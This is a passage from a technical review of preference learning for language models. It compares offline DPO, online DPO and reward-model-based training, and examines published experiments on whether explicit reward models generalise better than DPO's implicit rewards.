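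Changing the training pairs changes more than the source of the summaries. The best and worst of 25 samples may differ more clearly in quality than two summaries from the dataset. The reward model ranks them consistently, while human labellers often disagree. The online runs also multiply the logits by ten to match the sampling temperature, so the same β may not limit the policy's movement equally in practice. The run that starts from the offline policy uses that policy as its reference, which lets it drift further from the supervised model than a second pass of offline DPO would. None of these differences adds new human judgements, so the puzzle remains, but any of them could account for part of the gap.

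### Tests of rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues accept that the uncontrolled drift Song and colleagues found in offline DPO contributes to the gap between online and offline methods, but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding a KL penalty doesn't fully close the gap, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying near the reference policy matters little.

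They add that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the DPO loss restrains the policy only on its training pairs. In the online runs those pairs are text that the policy is likely to write, and in the offline runs they are largely other text, so the same regulariser might not restrain both equally.

Another possibility is that fresh samples make the computation easier even though they add no information. A Sudoku puzzle is easier to solve with more squares filled in, even if the original squares already determined the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues also generated and scored summaries for the prompts in the supervised dataset, which nearly tripled the online training set. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the 1.4B model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the 2.8B model, and both gains are within the noise.

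Adding more of these samples barely helped in the test, but the original batch may still have given a computational benefit that levelled off before more were added. The test also didn't examine the effect of when the policy trains on each sample, which made a large difference in Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment.

A reward model might also make better use of varied data than a policy can. Summaries from many models could teach it what good summaries have in common, while the policy learns little from text it would never write. If so, narrower data should shrink the gap. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from pairs of summaries by the supervised 1.4B model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. They then trained the reward model and the policies again:

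| Training on the narrower data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 56.8% |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 58.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 65.2% |

Swamy and colleagues emphasise the last row, where online training still improved the offline policy by 8.4 points, compared with 9.6 on the original data. Variety in the data therefore can't be the main source of the gain. In the middle row, however, the advantage of online training from the supervised model fell from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is about the size of the noise. They expected this, because the run mostly replaces GPT-4o's labels on one set of supervised-model samples with the reward model's labels on another.

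Together, the two rows suggest that part of the original advantage came from a mismatch between the human-labelled summaries and the summaries the model writes. Once the offline pairs came from the supervised model, another round of its samples added little, while samples from the improved policy added much more.

The 8.4-point gain also comes closer than any other result in this study to supporting the reward-peak argument. The reward model had trained only on low-temperature samples from the supervised model. It then ranked summaries from a policy that had moved away from that model, well enough that GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy, so the learned reward remained useful outside its training data, at least over this distance. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, because a second pass had added 2.5 points with the original data and this experiment has no run with two passes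 of offline DPO. GPT-4o also supplied both the labels and the final judgements, so the gain shows that the policy got better at satisfying GPT-4o, whose preferences may differ from people's.

Swamy and colleagues also compare how well reward models and policies evaluate new responses, and they propose that rewards are simpler to learn than policies. Both the comparison and the proposal imply that the matching-classes theorem leaves out something about how networks learn.

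### When the networks cannot represent the same things

The equivalence can fail when either network cannot represent what it needs to. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, while still assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They evaluate each policy by the standard KL-penalised objective, computed with the *true* reward. The reward model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters gives the true reward, and the policy network is misspecified if no setting gives the optimal policy.

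The four-response example can show each case, with β set to 0.5 and true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 0 for A, B, C and D. The feature values remain 1, 2, 3 and 5. There are unlimited comparison pairs, and both responses in each are sampled from the reference policy, so D appears in about 2% of them.

A model with a separate value for each response learns all four rewards correctly. A model tied to the feature can't, because A, B and C call for a slope of 1, while D should score below all of them. Its best fit is a slope of about 0.74. D pulls the slope down only slightly because it appears in so few pairs. The objective then comes out as follows, where "two-stage" means fitting a reward model and optimising it exactly:

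| | Reward model with separate values | Reward model tied to the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with separate values | Both methods 2.29 | Two-stage 0.75, DPO 2.29 |
| Policy tied to the feature | Two-stage 1.86, DPO 0.75 | Both methods 0.75 |

The reference policy itself scores 1.67, so a result of 0.75 is worse than no training at all.

The pattern matches the general results of Shi and colleagues. Two-stage training and DPO perform equally well if the policy and reward model are both flexible enough, or if both are misspecified in the same way. If only the policy is misspecified, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. If only the reward model is misspecified, DPO does at least as well as two-stage training, because it learns directly from the comparisons rather than through the faulty reward model. If both are misspecified in different ways, either method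 can do better.

Online training has the advantage only when the policy alone is misspecified. DPO gives the slope of 0.74, and the resulting policy writes D 41% of the time. DPO's loss weights errors about D by how often the *reference* policy writes D, which is hardly ever, whereas two-stage training weights them by how often the *new* policy does. As D becomes common, its low score lowers the average reward, so the best available slope is only about 0.28, and the policy writes D about 6% of the time.

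The same thing can happen with a real peak. If D were worth 9 instead of 0, the DPO policy would write it about 71% of the time and the two-stage policy more than 99.9% of the time. So online training can do better at a rare peak even when the comparisons cover it, provided the reward model can represent the peak's true score and the policy has to compromise.

Shi and colleagues also study online DPO, but they label each fresh pair using the true preferences. This is why online DPO can beat both other methods in their results when the two networks are misspecified in the same way. In the bottom-right case of the example, sampling from the current policy produces D more often, the true labels mark it as bad, and the objective rises from 0.75 to about 1.86. If the labels instead followed the frozen reward model's preference probabilities, a policy with that model's slope of 0.74 would fit them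 perfectly wherever the pairs came from, and online DPO would stay at 0.75. The result therefore depends on fresh human judgements or an equally good substitute, and neither is available in the case that needs explaining.

Even with true labels, online DPO can do no better than offline DPO. Shi and colleagues construct such a case, in which only the policy is misspecified and both methods fall short of two-stage training, even though online DPO uses a carefully designed sampler called PILAF. PILAF draws some of its pairs from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy and the other from a version pulled back towards it. When the policy and reward model are both flexible enough, this sampler makes a step on the online DPO loss approximate a step on the true objective, although the approximation can break down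 if the rewards span a wide range or the policy still fits them badly. Better sampling can therefore improve the training steps, but it can't always make up for a policy class that doesn't contain the optimal policy.

It is hard to say which case real models fall into. Shi and colleagues give InstructGPT as an example of unequal capacity, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. If the smaller reward model were the misspecified one, DPO should do better, but most comparisons find the opposite.

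The networks in the Reddit experiment were the same size, but that doesn't guarantee that they can represent the same functions. The reward model scores a complete summary, while the policy has to choose each token before the later ones exist. A misspecified policy is therefore a plausible cause of the gap. If it were the main cause, one might expect larger policies to narrow the gap. Going from 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters changed the advantage of online DPO, when started from the supervised model, only from 6.4 points to 5.9, which is well within the noise. The reward model also doubled in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the policy's capacity.

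### When data are limited

The methods can also come apart when both networks are able to represent the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward learner that looks for a *sparse* solution, with few non-zero weights, can exploit this. They show that DPO can distort the structure of the reward, and that it needs many more comparisons in this task. With $n$ comparisons, the estimation errors are of the order of

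$$\frac{d}{n}\ \text{or more (DPO)}, \qquad \frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{(reward learning limited to } k \text{ features)},$$

up to further logarithmic factors for reward learning. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, these come to about 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. An estimator that only penalises large weights, without a hard limit on how many are non-zero, has a weaker guarantee of about 0.03.

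This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the comparisons already contain the evidence about the ten relevant features, and searching for sparse solutions helps reward learning extract it. It is also consistent with the equivalence theorems, because limiting the reward model to sparse solutions makes its class smaller than the policy's.

The construction shows that fitting a reward model first can reduce the data needed, but it relies on an estimator designed to find sparse rewards. Developers usually fit reward models by ordinary gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, without an explicit sparsity constraint. For the result to explain the Reddit experiment, ordinary training would have to favour simple reward functions even without such a constraint, and the reward for a good summary would have to be simple in the same sense.

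## Whether reward models generalise better than policies

The reward-peak argument assumes that a reward model's ranking of responses outside the preference data is more reliable than the incidental changes offline training makes to their odds. In the four-response example, the reward model has to rank the unseen response D correctly more often than offline training happens to move D's odds in the right direction.

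DPO's implicit reward ranks response D above response C exactly when training has raised D's probability by a larger factor than C's. Researchers can therefore partly test whether reward models generalise better than policies by giving an explicit and an implicit reward model the same held-out pairs and counting how often each scores the preferred response higher.

A policy that ranks well can still write badly, though. Suppose training raises C's probability from 20% to 40% and D's from one in a million to one in a thousand. The implicit reward correctly puts D first, because D's probability grew a thousandfold and C's only doubled. The policy still writes C 400 times as often as D. So there are three different things to test:

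- *Ranking new responses to familiar prompts*, which a reward model has to do as the policy changes during online training.
- *Ranking responses to new kinds of prompt*, which matters when developers run online training on prompts unlike those in the preference data.
- *Generating good responses*, which is what the argument is ultimately about.

Most of the published evidence concerns ranking.

### Accuracy on other datasets

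Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. In three of their five settings, they trained on one dataset (UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena conversations or Anthropic's HH-RLHF) and tested on the other two plus Nectar, WebGPT and a summarisation dataset. Averaging their results over the three training sets gives these accuracies:

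| Model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of runs on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in 95% of runs on the other datasets. Across all five settings, Lin and colleagues reported that the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

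The shift reduced accuracy far more than the choice of reward model did. Averaged over the three models, explicit accuracy fell by about 10 points on the other datasets and implicit accuracy by about 13. Some of that fall may come from a difference in labellers rather than from extrapolation, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, while people labelled the other four datasets. A reward model that had learned GPT-4's preferences perfectly would still lose accuracy on human labels.

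The remaining two settings use only Gemma 2B and change one thing at a time. To change the responses, the researchers kept UltraFeedback's prompts but generated new answers with Llama 3 8B, both before and after iterative DPO, and had GPT-4 choose the better ones. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same group of people. The implicit model did worse in both settings. The test with new Llama answers is the closest of these to online training, where the prompts may stay the same while the policy changes.

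The explicit model's average advantage also reversed in some settings. Gemma 2B's implicit model did slightly better than the explicit one when Lin and colleagues trained on Arena and tested on UltraFeedback or Nectar, and when they trained on HH-RLHF and tested on summaries. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the Arena-trained implicit model averaged 60.1% and the explicit one 56.3%. When trained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 6 or 7 points higher than the implicit one. The choice of training data therefore affects the size of the explicit model's advantage and sometimes changes which model does better.

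Tuning also affects the comparison. Lin and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of passes and DPO's β by validation accuracy on UltraFeedback. During that search, the implicit accuracy of Gemma 7B ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%, a spread nearly as large as the average gap between the two kinds of model on other datasets. A less careful search could easily exaggerate or hide that gap.

### Separating the reference policy from token-wise scoring

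DPO's implicit reward differs from an explicit one both in scoring token by token and in using the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues separate the two effects with their "local" reward model, which drops only the reference policy. They trained all three kinds on the Reddit comparisons and measured the likelihood that each gave to held-out labels:

| Reward model | Token by token? | Reference policy? | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
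|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (implicit) | Yes | Yes | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Local | Yes | No | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit | No | No | 0.593 | 0.610 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. Removing the reference policy closes 0.041 of the 0.067 gap at 1.4B and 0.053 of the 0.065 gap at 2.8B. Scoring the whole response once, instead of token by token, closes the rest. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of DPO's disadvantage as a classifier comes from the reference policy.

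However, likelihood depends on both ranking and confidence. A model that ranked every pair correctly, but always with a reward gap of only 0.1, would score 0.525. DPO's implicit reward starts at zero for every response. Swamy and colleagues trained DPO at a tenth of the explicit model's learning rate and used a different β for the local model. Some of the differences in likelihood may therefore reflect how far apart training pushed the scores.

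Their best-of-N test avoids this problem because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which response comes first. They drew up to 25 summaries per post from the supervised model or the offline DPO policy and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. GPT-4o was again the judge. Once N was large enough, the results followed the order in the table at both model sizes and for both sources of samples. The explicit model did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst.

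This confirms the order, but only near the policy that generated the samples. Best-of-25 can make a response at most 25 times as likely, and its KL divergence from that policy is at most about 2.3, compared with 45 to 69 for the DPO policies that Song and colleagues trained on summaries. The low sampling temperature narrows the range of responses further, so a reward model could pass this test and still be wrong about a peak far from these samples.

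The gap in likelihood also appears on held-out pairs from the original dataset, before any distribution shift. Swamy and colleagues point out that better performance in distribution often goes with better performance outside it, but that this leaves unexplained why the explicit model is better in distribution. The gap also matters for the reward-peak argument, because if explicit reward models are better classifiers everywhere, online training could gain by re-ranking ordinary responses, and the peak needn't lie outside the data.

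Lin and colleagues found roughly equal accuracy in distribution, which seems to conflict with this result. The two experiments differ in their models, datasets, measures and tuning, so either result could depend on the set-up.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

A sharper test changes the words of a response but keeps its meaning. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models, then tested them on paraphrases of the eight responses.

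Both the explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing. Training had raised the probability of reworded disagreement by a larger factor than that of reworded agreement, even though agreement was labelled as the preferred response. A policy trained this way might still agree with everything, as long as it used only the four phrasings it had learned.

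Eight handwritten responses are an extreme case, and the results on ordinary preference data are less one-sided. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, with three random seeds each. For the chat models, the reworded test used UltraFeedback responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For the mathematics models, the reworded test used a different set of mathematics problems, and the new subjects were chat and code.

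| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics models support the assumption most clearly. The two kinds were equally accurate on the original dataset, but the implicit models did little better than guessing on a different set of mathematics problems.

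With UltraFeedback, rewording lowered accuracy more for the explicit models (8.7 points) than for the implicit ones (4.4). The explicit models stayed ahead only because they had started more than 10 points ahead. So on chat, as in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, much of the advantage outside the data carries over from an advantage inside it.

The advantage of explicit reward models disappears or reverses on new subjects. After training on chat, implicit models ranked mathematics and code responses correctly 72% of the time, almost 10 percentage points more than explicit models. After training on mathematics, neither kind ranked chat and code responses much better than chance. These results are the main evidence against the claim that reward models always generalise better. Razin and colleagues leave open whether implicit models consistently do better in some cases, and why. The results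 matter less to a developer whose online training uses the same kinds of prompt as the preference data than to one who extends the training to new tasks.

Their results also show that the reference policy can't be the whole reason for the gap. Removing it helped implicit models on the Reddit summaries, but implicit models trained without one still generalised worse than explicit models. The main conclusions held for another kind of explicit reward model, which scores a response by the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is good.

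A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests how reward models cope with diverse preferences. It includes one implicit model, the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B, alongside explicit models of similar size:

| Reward model | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 68.0% | 46.6% |
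| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Explicit | 61.9% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |

The implicit model comes last in this group, but the developers trained these models on different data and for different purposes. The two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ by more than 3 points, so training choices alone can produce gaps of that size. Comparing the benchmark's columns is more useful than comparing the models. Even the best model in the table picks the right response from a set less than half the time, although it gets 70% of pairs right. Online training towards a peak depends on the highest-scoring responses, where average accuracy on pairs can make a reward model look more reliable than it is.

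### From ranking to generating

To test what a better ranking is worth, Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to train a policy. They first trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback with DPO. The resulting policy then wrote eight responses to each of a new set of prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and another round of DPO trained on those pairs. In one version the scores came from the DPO policy's own implicit reward, and in the other from an explicit model trained on the same UltraFeedback comparisons. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

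| Scores from | Starting model | After offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The explicit model added 3.8 points to offline DPO and the implicit model added 1.0. This experiment is the closest one here to the comparison needed to test the reward-peak argument, because both versions began with the same policy and the same human information, and the outcome measured was writing quality. But it used only one small model and one benchmark, and Lin and colleagues report no spread across seeds for it. The explicit Gemma 2B model was also more accurate on UltraFeedback itself (77.5% against 74.8%), so its advantage in training may not come from generalising better outside the data.

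The difference may also arise because a policy that scores its own samples with its implicit reward can repeat the mistakes it made when generating them. A separate network could correct some of these mistakes even if it were no more accurate overall. Scoring the samples with the implicit reward of a second, independently trained DPO policy would test this, but the experiment has no such run.

Self-scoring can still help. Swamy and colleagues found that using a DPO policy's implicit reward to choose among its samples improved the win rate, though by less than using an explicit reward model. The policy's probabilities therefore contained information about quality that ordinary sampling did not fully use. But Tang and colleagues' policies could not reliably rank their own samples.

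Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, test generation directly, on prompts whose rules change after training. In their card game, a model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, and in the test they count as 11, 12 and 13. In a street-navigation task, the model trains with compass directions and then has to use "left" and "right". The researchers gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some supervised training, then continued with either more supervised training or PPO. These are the results under the new rules, as the percentage of games solved or of navigation steps chosen correctly:

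| Task | Before further training | After PPO | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance under rules the model had not trained on, while supervised training reduced it, almost to nothing in the navigation tasks. The pattern was similar when the researchers changed the city or the colour of the cards.

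Swamy and colleagues cite this as evidence of the same phenomenon in visual reasoning, but it bears only indirectly on learned rewards. A program checked every answer, so no reward model had to extrapolate from human comparisons. The offline baseline imitated correct answers and had no rejected responses to make less likely, so the results don't show how DPO would have performed. If anything, they show that a policy network can generalise well to new prompts with suitable training.

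Later work also questions how much of the difference in generalisation comes from reinforcement learning itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data of vision-language models and proposes filtering the supervised data to narrow the gap. It also notes earlier findings that supervised training on a stronger model's outputs can match or beat reinforcement learning in some settings, particularly when relatively small models are trained to reason.

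## Two explanations of the reward model's advantage

An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same checkpoint and train on the same comparisons with the same loss. In that case, they differ only in how they turn the network's hidden states (the vectors it computes from the text so far) into a score. The explicit model applies one linear layer to the hidden state after the last token. The implicit model keeps the ordinary output layer and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. It isn't obvious why this difference should change how well the model ranks unfamiliar responses.

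Swamy and colleagues argue that for many tasks a good reward function is simpler than a good policy, so learning it takes fewer comparisons. Razin and colleagues, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the reward model's advantage to the output layer, which ties what the implicit model learns to the particular tokens in its training responses. They also present evidence that the difficulty of generating good responses is not the cause.

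### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, a difference called a *generation-verification gap*. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. We can check a proposed route by looking up each step in the list of edges, but no known method finds such routes quickly in every large graph.

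Learning from comparisons may show the same asymmetry. In a maze example from Swamy and colleagues, a reward model learning to judge paths needs some comparisons in which a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall beats other paths. A policy learning to walk the maze directly needs comparisons that determine the best direction at every cell.

The usual statistical argument is that learning takes fewer examples when the function comes from a small set of simple functions than when it comes from a large set. That doesn't apply directly here, because a reward model built from the same network as the policy can represent just as many functions. Swamy and colleagues reply that large networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions from few examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. They list several proposed reasons, such as a bias towards small weights,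 but don't commit to any.

So the account requires that the reward be simpler than its optimal policy and that training favour simple functions. If both conditions hold, fitting the reward model finds a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for it. Offline training must instead search over all policies, including those that are optimal only for very complicated rewards.

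Swamy and colleagues prove a theorem about this restricted choice. It applies to any subset of the possible reward functions, whose members we call simple. If we fit the best simple reward to the comparisons and then compute its optimal policy, with a bonus for entropy, we get the policy that best fits the comparisons among all policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The theorem assumes that the policy network can represent the optimal policy for every simple reward. This is a weaker assumption than the matching classes in the equivalence theorems, because the network need not represent the optimal policy for every complicated reward.

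As in the derivation of DPO, an optimal policy's log-probabilities match its reward up to a constant that cancels in every comparison, so the policy fits the comparisons exactly as well as the reward does. The best-fitting reward must therefore lead to the best-fitting policy.

In the four-response example, suppose the simple rewards are those proportional to the feature. If offline DPO considers only the policies that are optimal for such rewards, it gives the same result as two-stage training. Swamy and colleagues see no clear way to restrict a real policy like this except by fitting a reward model first.

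The proof works for any subset of rewards, simple or complicated, so the theorem can't show that a reward model finds a simple reward or that people's preferences are simple. If the true reward lies outside the subset, restricting the reward model to that subset can make the policy worse, as in the cases where Shi and colleagues misspecify only the reward model. But the theorem shows how a bias toward simple rewards could help two-stage training if it happens to suit the task, even without extra information about what people prefer.

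### Why an implicit reward resembles a Q-function

Swamy and colleagues argue that a policy can be harder to learn than a reward, even though DPO's derivation makes the two interchangeable. In their account, the policy's token probabilities correspond to what reinforcement-learning researchers call a *Q-function*, which is more complicated than the reward. It gives the value of taking an action now, given everything that could follow. Rafailov and co-authors had pointed out in 2024 that a Q-function describes a DPO model better than a reward function does.

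With an entropy bonus and β = 1, the value of adding token $a$ to a partial response $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a} e^{\,r(x,y)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\,Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\,Q(s,a')}}.$$

The sum runs over every complete response that begins with $s$ and then $a$. The second formula is a softmax, so the optimal policy's next-token logits are its Q-values, up to a constant that doesn't change the probabilities.

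Suppose a summary can open with "My" or "Someone", and each opening has 100 possible completions. Every completion of "Someone" has a reward of 1. After "My", one completion has a reward of 5 and the other 99 have a reward of 0. The Q-values are 5.51 for "My" and 5.61 for "Someone", so the optimal policy opens with "My" 48% of the time. If the one good completion had a reward of 6, that would rise to 65%. To get the first word right, the policy has to account for all 200 possible summaries, whereas an explicit reward model only has to score finished summaries.

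An exponential is enough to convert a Q-function to a policy, and a logarithm to convert it back. Computing either one from a reward requires summing over all the completions, which is the hard part of reinforcement learning. DPO fits token probabilities directly to the comparisons, so it has to learn the result of that calculation from them.

This argument is stronger for writing responses than for ranking them. DPO's loss depends only on the sum of the token values in each response, so a policy can rank many pairs correctly while getting individual token values wrong. Those errors matter more when the policy writes a response one token at a time.

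### Tests on summaries

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues sampled up to 25 summaries per post from supervised policies with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, then used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best. For the large policy, the smallest reward model did almost as well as the largest. Larger reward models brought no clear improvement for the small policy either, but the larger policy produced better summaries.

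This fits the account, but the plateau could have other causes. Noise in the human labels could limit all three reward models equally. Sampling at a low temperature may also have made the samples too similar for a better reward model to make a difference. The test also measures how large a network each job needs, whereas the account is about how many comparisons each job needs.

In another experiment, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, and online DPO from the supervised model kept a lead of about 10 to 12 points over offline DPO. If their explanation is right, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy everywhere. They suggest that the available dataset is still far too small for that, and that the reward model may learn more complicated rewards as the data grow. Both are possible, but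 this result gives little support to an explanation that allows for either a steady or a shrinking gap.

In their more demanding tests, they tried to remove the generation-verification gap and see whether the advantage of online training disappeared too. In one, they shortened the summaries to two words and lowered the token limit from 53 to 5. Summaries this short come close to the single-token case, in which there are no later tokens to plan for and a softmax turns rewards directly into the optimal policy.

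In the other test, they made the reward more complicated by ranking summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. Neither the reward model nor the policy has access to the reference. To predict the score exactly, a reward model would need a table of all the reference summaries, and anyone with that table could write a perfect summary by copying from it.

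| Test | Supervised model | Offline DPO | Online DPO from the offline policy | Offline DPO, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 6.3% | 21.9% | 23.2% | – |
| ROUGE-L score | – | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

Online training added 1.3 points for two-word summaries, but 9.6 points for ordinary summaries written by a model of the same size. With ROUGE-L, online training added nothing, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly. Swamy and colleagues had predicted both results.

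However, both tests change several things at once. For the two-word summaries, GPT-4o wrote the candidates, chose the winners, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results. In the main experiment, people labelled summaries from many models. With two-word outputs, 25 low-temperature samples may also include only a few distinct summaries, in which case re-ranking them would achieve little even if the reward model ranked them far more accurately than the policy did.

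ROUGE-L scores a summary against a reference summary that the reward model isn't given. A summary can lose because the reference used a different word. Such labels would be hard for any reward model to predict, and online training with a poor reward model helps little, regardless of how hard judging is relative to writing. One control would be to corrupt the labels for a simple reward until the reward model was as inaccurate as it is with ROUGE-L, then check whether online training still helped. Swamy and colleagues don't report this experiment.

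### Reliance on particular tokens

Razin and colleagues look for the cause in the way a training step changes the scores of other responses. The simplest case has responses of one token each. Let $h$ be the hidden state after the prompt and $U_v$ the output vector for token $v$, so that the token's logit is $\langle U_v, h\rangle$. The softmax denominator cancels when DPO compares two log-probabilities, leaving

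$$\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x) = \langle U_{y_w} - U_{y_l},\, h\rangle.$$

If training leaves the hidden states fixed, it changes only the output vectors of tokens that appear in the comparisons. For two tokens that appear in none of them, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal, and the model ranks them no better than chance.

An explicit reward model has a single weight vector for all responses. A training step changes the score of a new response in proportion to

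$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\ h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where each $h$ is the hidden state after a prompt and its response. The score rises if the new response's hidden state is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Pretrained networks tend to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, so training on "great" can also raise the score of "excellent".

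Razin and colleagues prove this for fixed hidden states and one-token responses, assuming both networks can fit the training comparisons perfectly. On pairs of responses that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, with ties counting as half. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every such pair that the *max-margin separator* ranks correctly. This separator is the linear rule that divides the preferred training responses from the rejected ones by the widest margin. The separator's accuracy on new responses depends on how well the hidden states capture what people prefer.

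In the four-response example, online training had the advantage only when the reward model was tied to shared features and the policy had separate values. The theorem reproduces that combination.

Real training also changes the hidden states, which lets an implicit model affect tokens it hasn't trained on, as when "Yes" gained probability in the "No" and "Never" example. Repeated wording also helps. Im and Li proved in 2025, in a setting much like this one, that implicit models can generalise to new prompts when the responses stay the same.

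For longer responses, the theory allows implicit models to do worse than guessing. Suppose that in some context the policy gives "great" a probability of 40%, "excellent" 40% and "poor" 20%. A training step that makes "great" more likely there changes its log-probability in proportion to +0.56 and that of "excellent" in proportion to −0.44. The step makes "excellent" less likely because the two synonyms compete for the same probability. Similarly, a step that makes a rejected wording less likely can make other wordings of the same bad answer more likely. With one-token responses to the same prompt, these side effects shift all unseen tokens equally. In longer responses, the preferred and rejected words usually follow different text, so the side effects need not balance.

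This would explain why the implicit models ranked paraphrased responses far worse than chance. Razin and colleagues also checked the max-margin separator in that experiment. It ranked the paraphrased agreement above the paraphrased disagreement in every case for the instruction-tuned models and in about 97% of cases for the base models, so the hidden states contained the information the explicit models needed.

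The same theory offers a reason for the gap on ordinary held-out comparisons, which Swamy and colleagues left unexplained in their tests of generalisation. New chat responses often resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words, so Razin and colleagues regard them as a mild form of rewording. Similarity of meaning helps less on entirely new subjects, and the theory gives explicit models no particular advantage there. This is consistent with explicit models losing their lead on mathematics and code, but it doesn't explain why the implicit models trained on chat did better.

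Razin and colleagues tested whether the gap could instead arise because an implicit reward model's score depends on the hidden states after every token, when the meaning of the response is still incomplete. They trained explicit reward models on all the intermediate hidden states too, and found that this didn't explain the gap. So using the intermediate hidden states seems to do less harm than scoring a response through the probabilities of its tokens.

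Explicit models also separated responses more widely. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, the two responses' scores differed by an average of 1.01 standard deviations of the reward for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Like higher reward variance, a wider gap can speed up policy-gradient training, but it can't explain the results of online DPO on Reddit summaries.

### Learning to check without learning to write

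Razin and colleagues argue against the idea that implicit models rank badly because they must also learn to generate. They start with a task in which every response is either correct or incorrect. Multiplying the reference policy's probability for each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, gives a new policy whose implicit reward is exactly $\delta$ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one. This policy ranks all pairs perfectly, but it is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy to write a correct response.

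With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, that factor is about 148. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy writes one about once in seven million, so it almost never produces a correct answer even though it judges answers perfectly.

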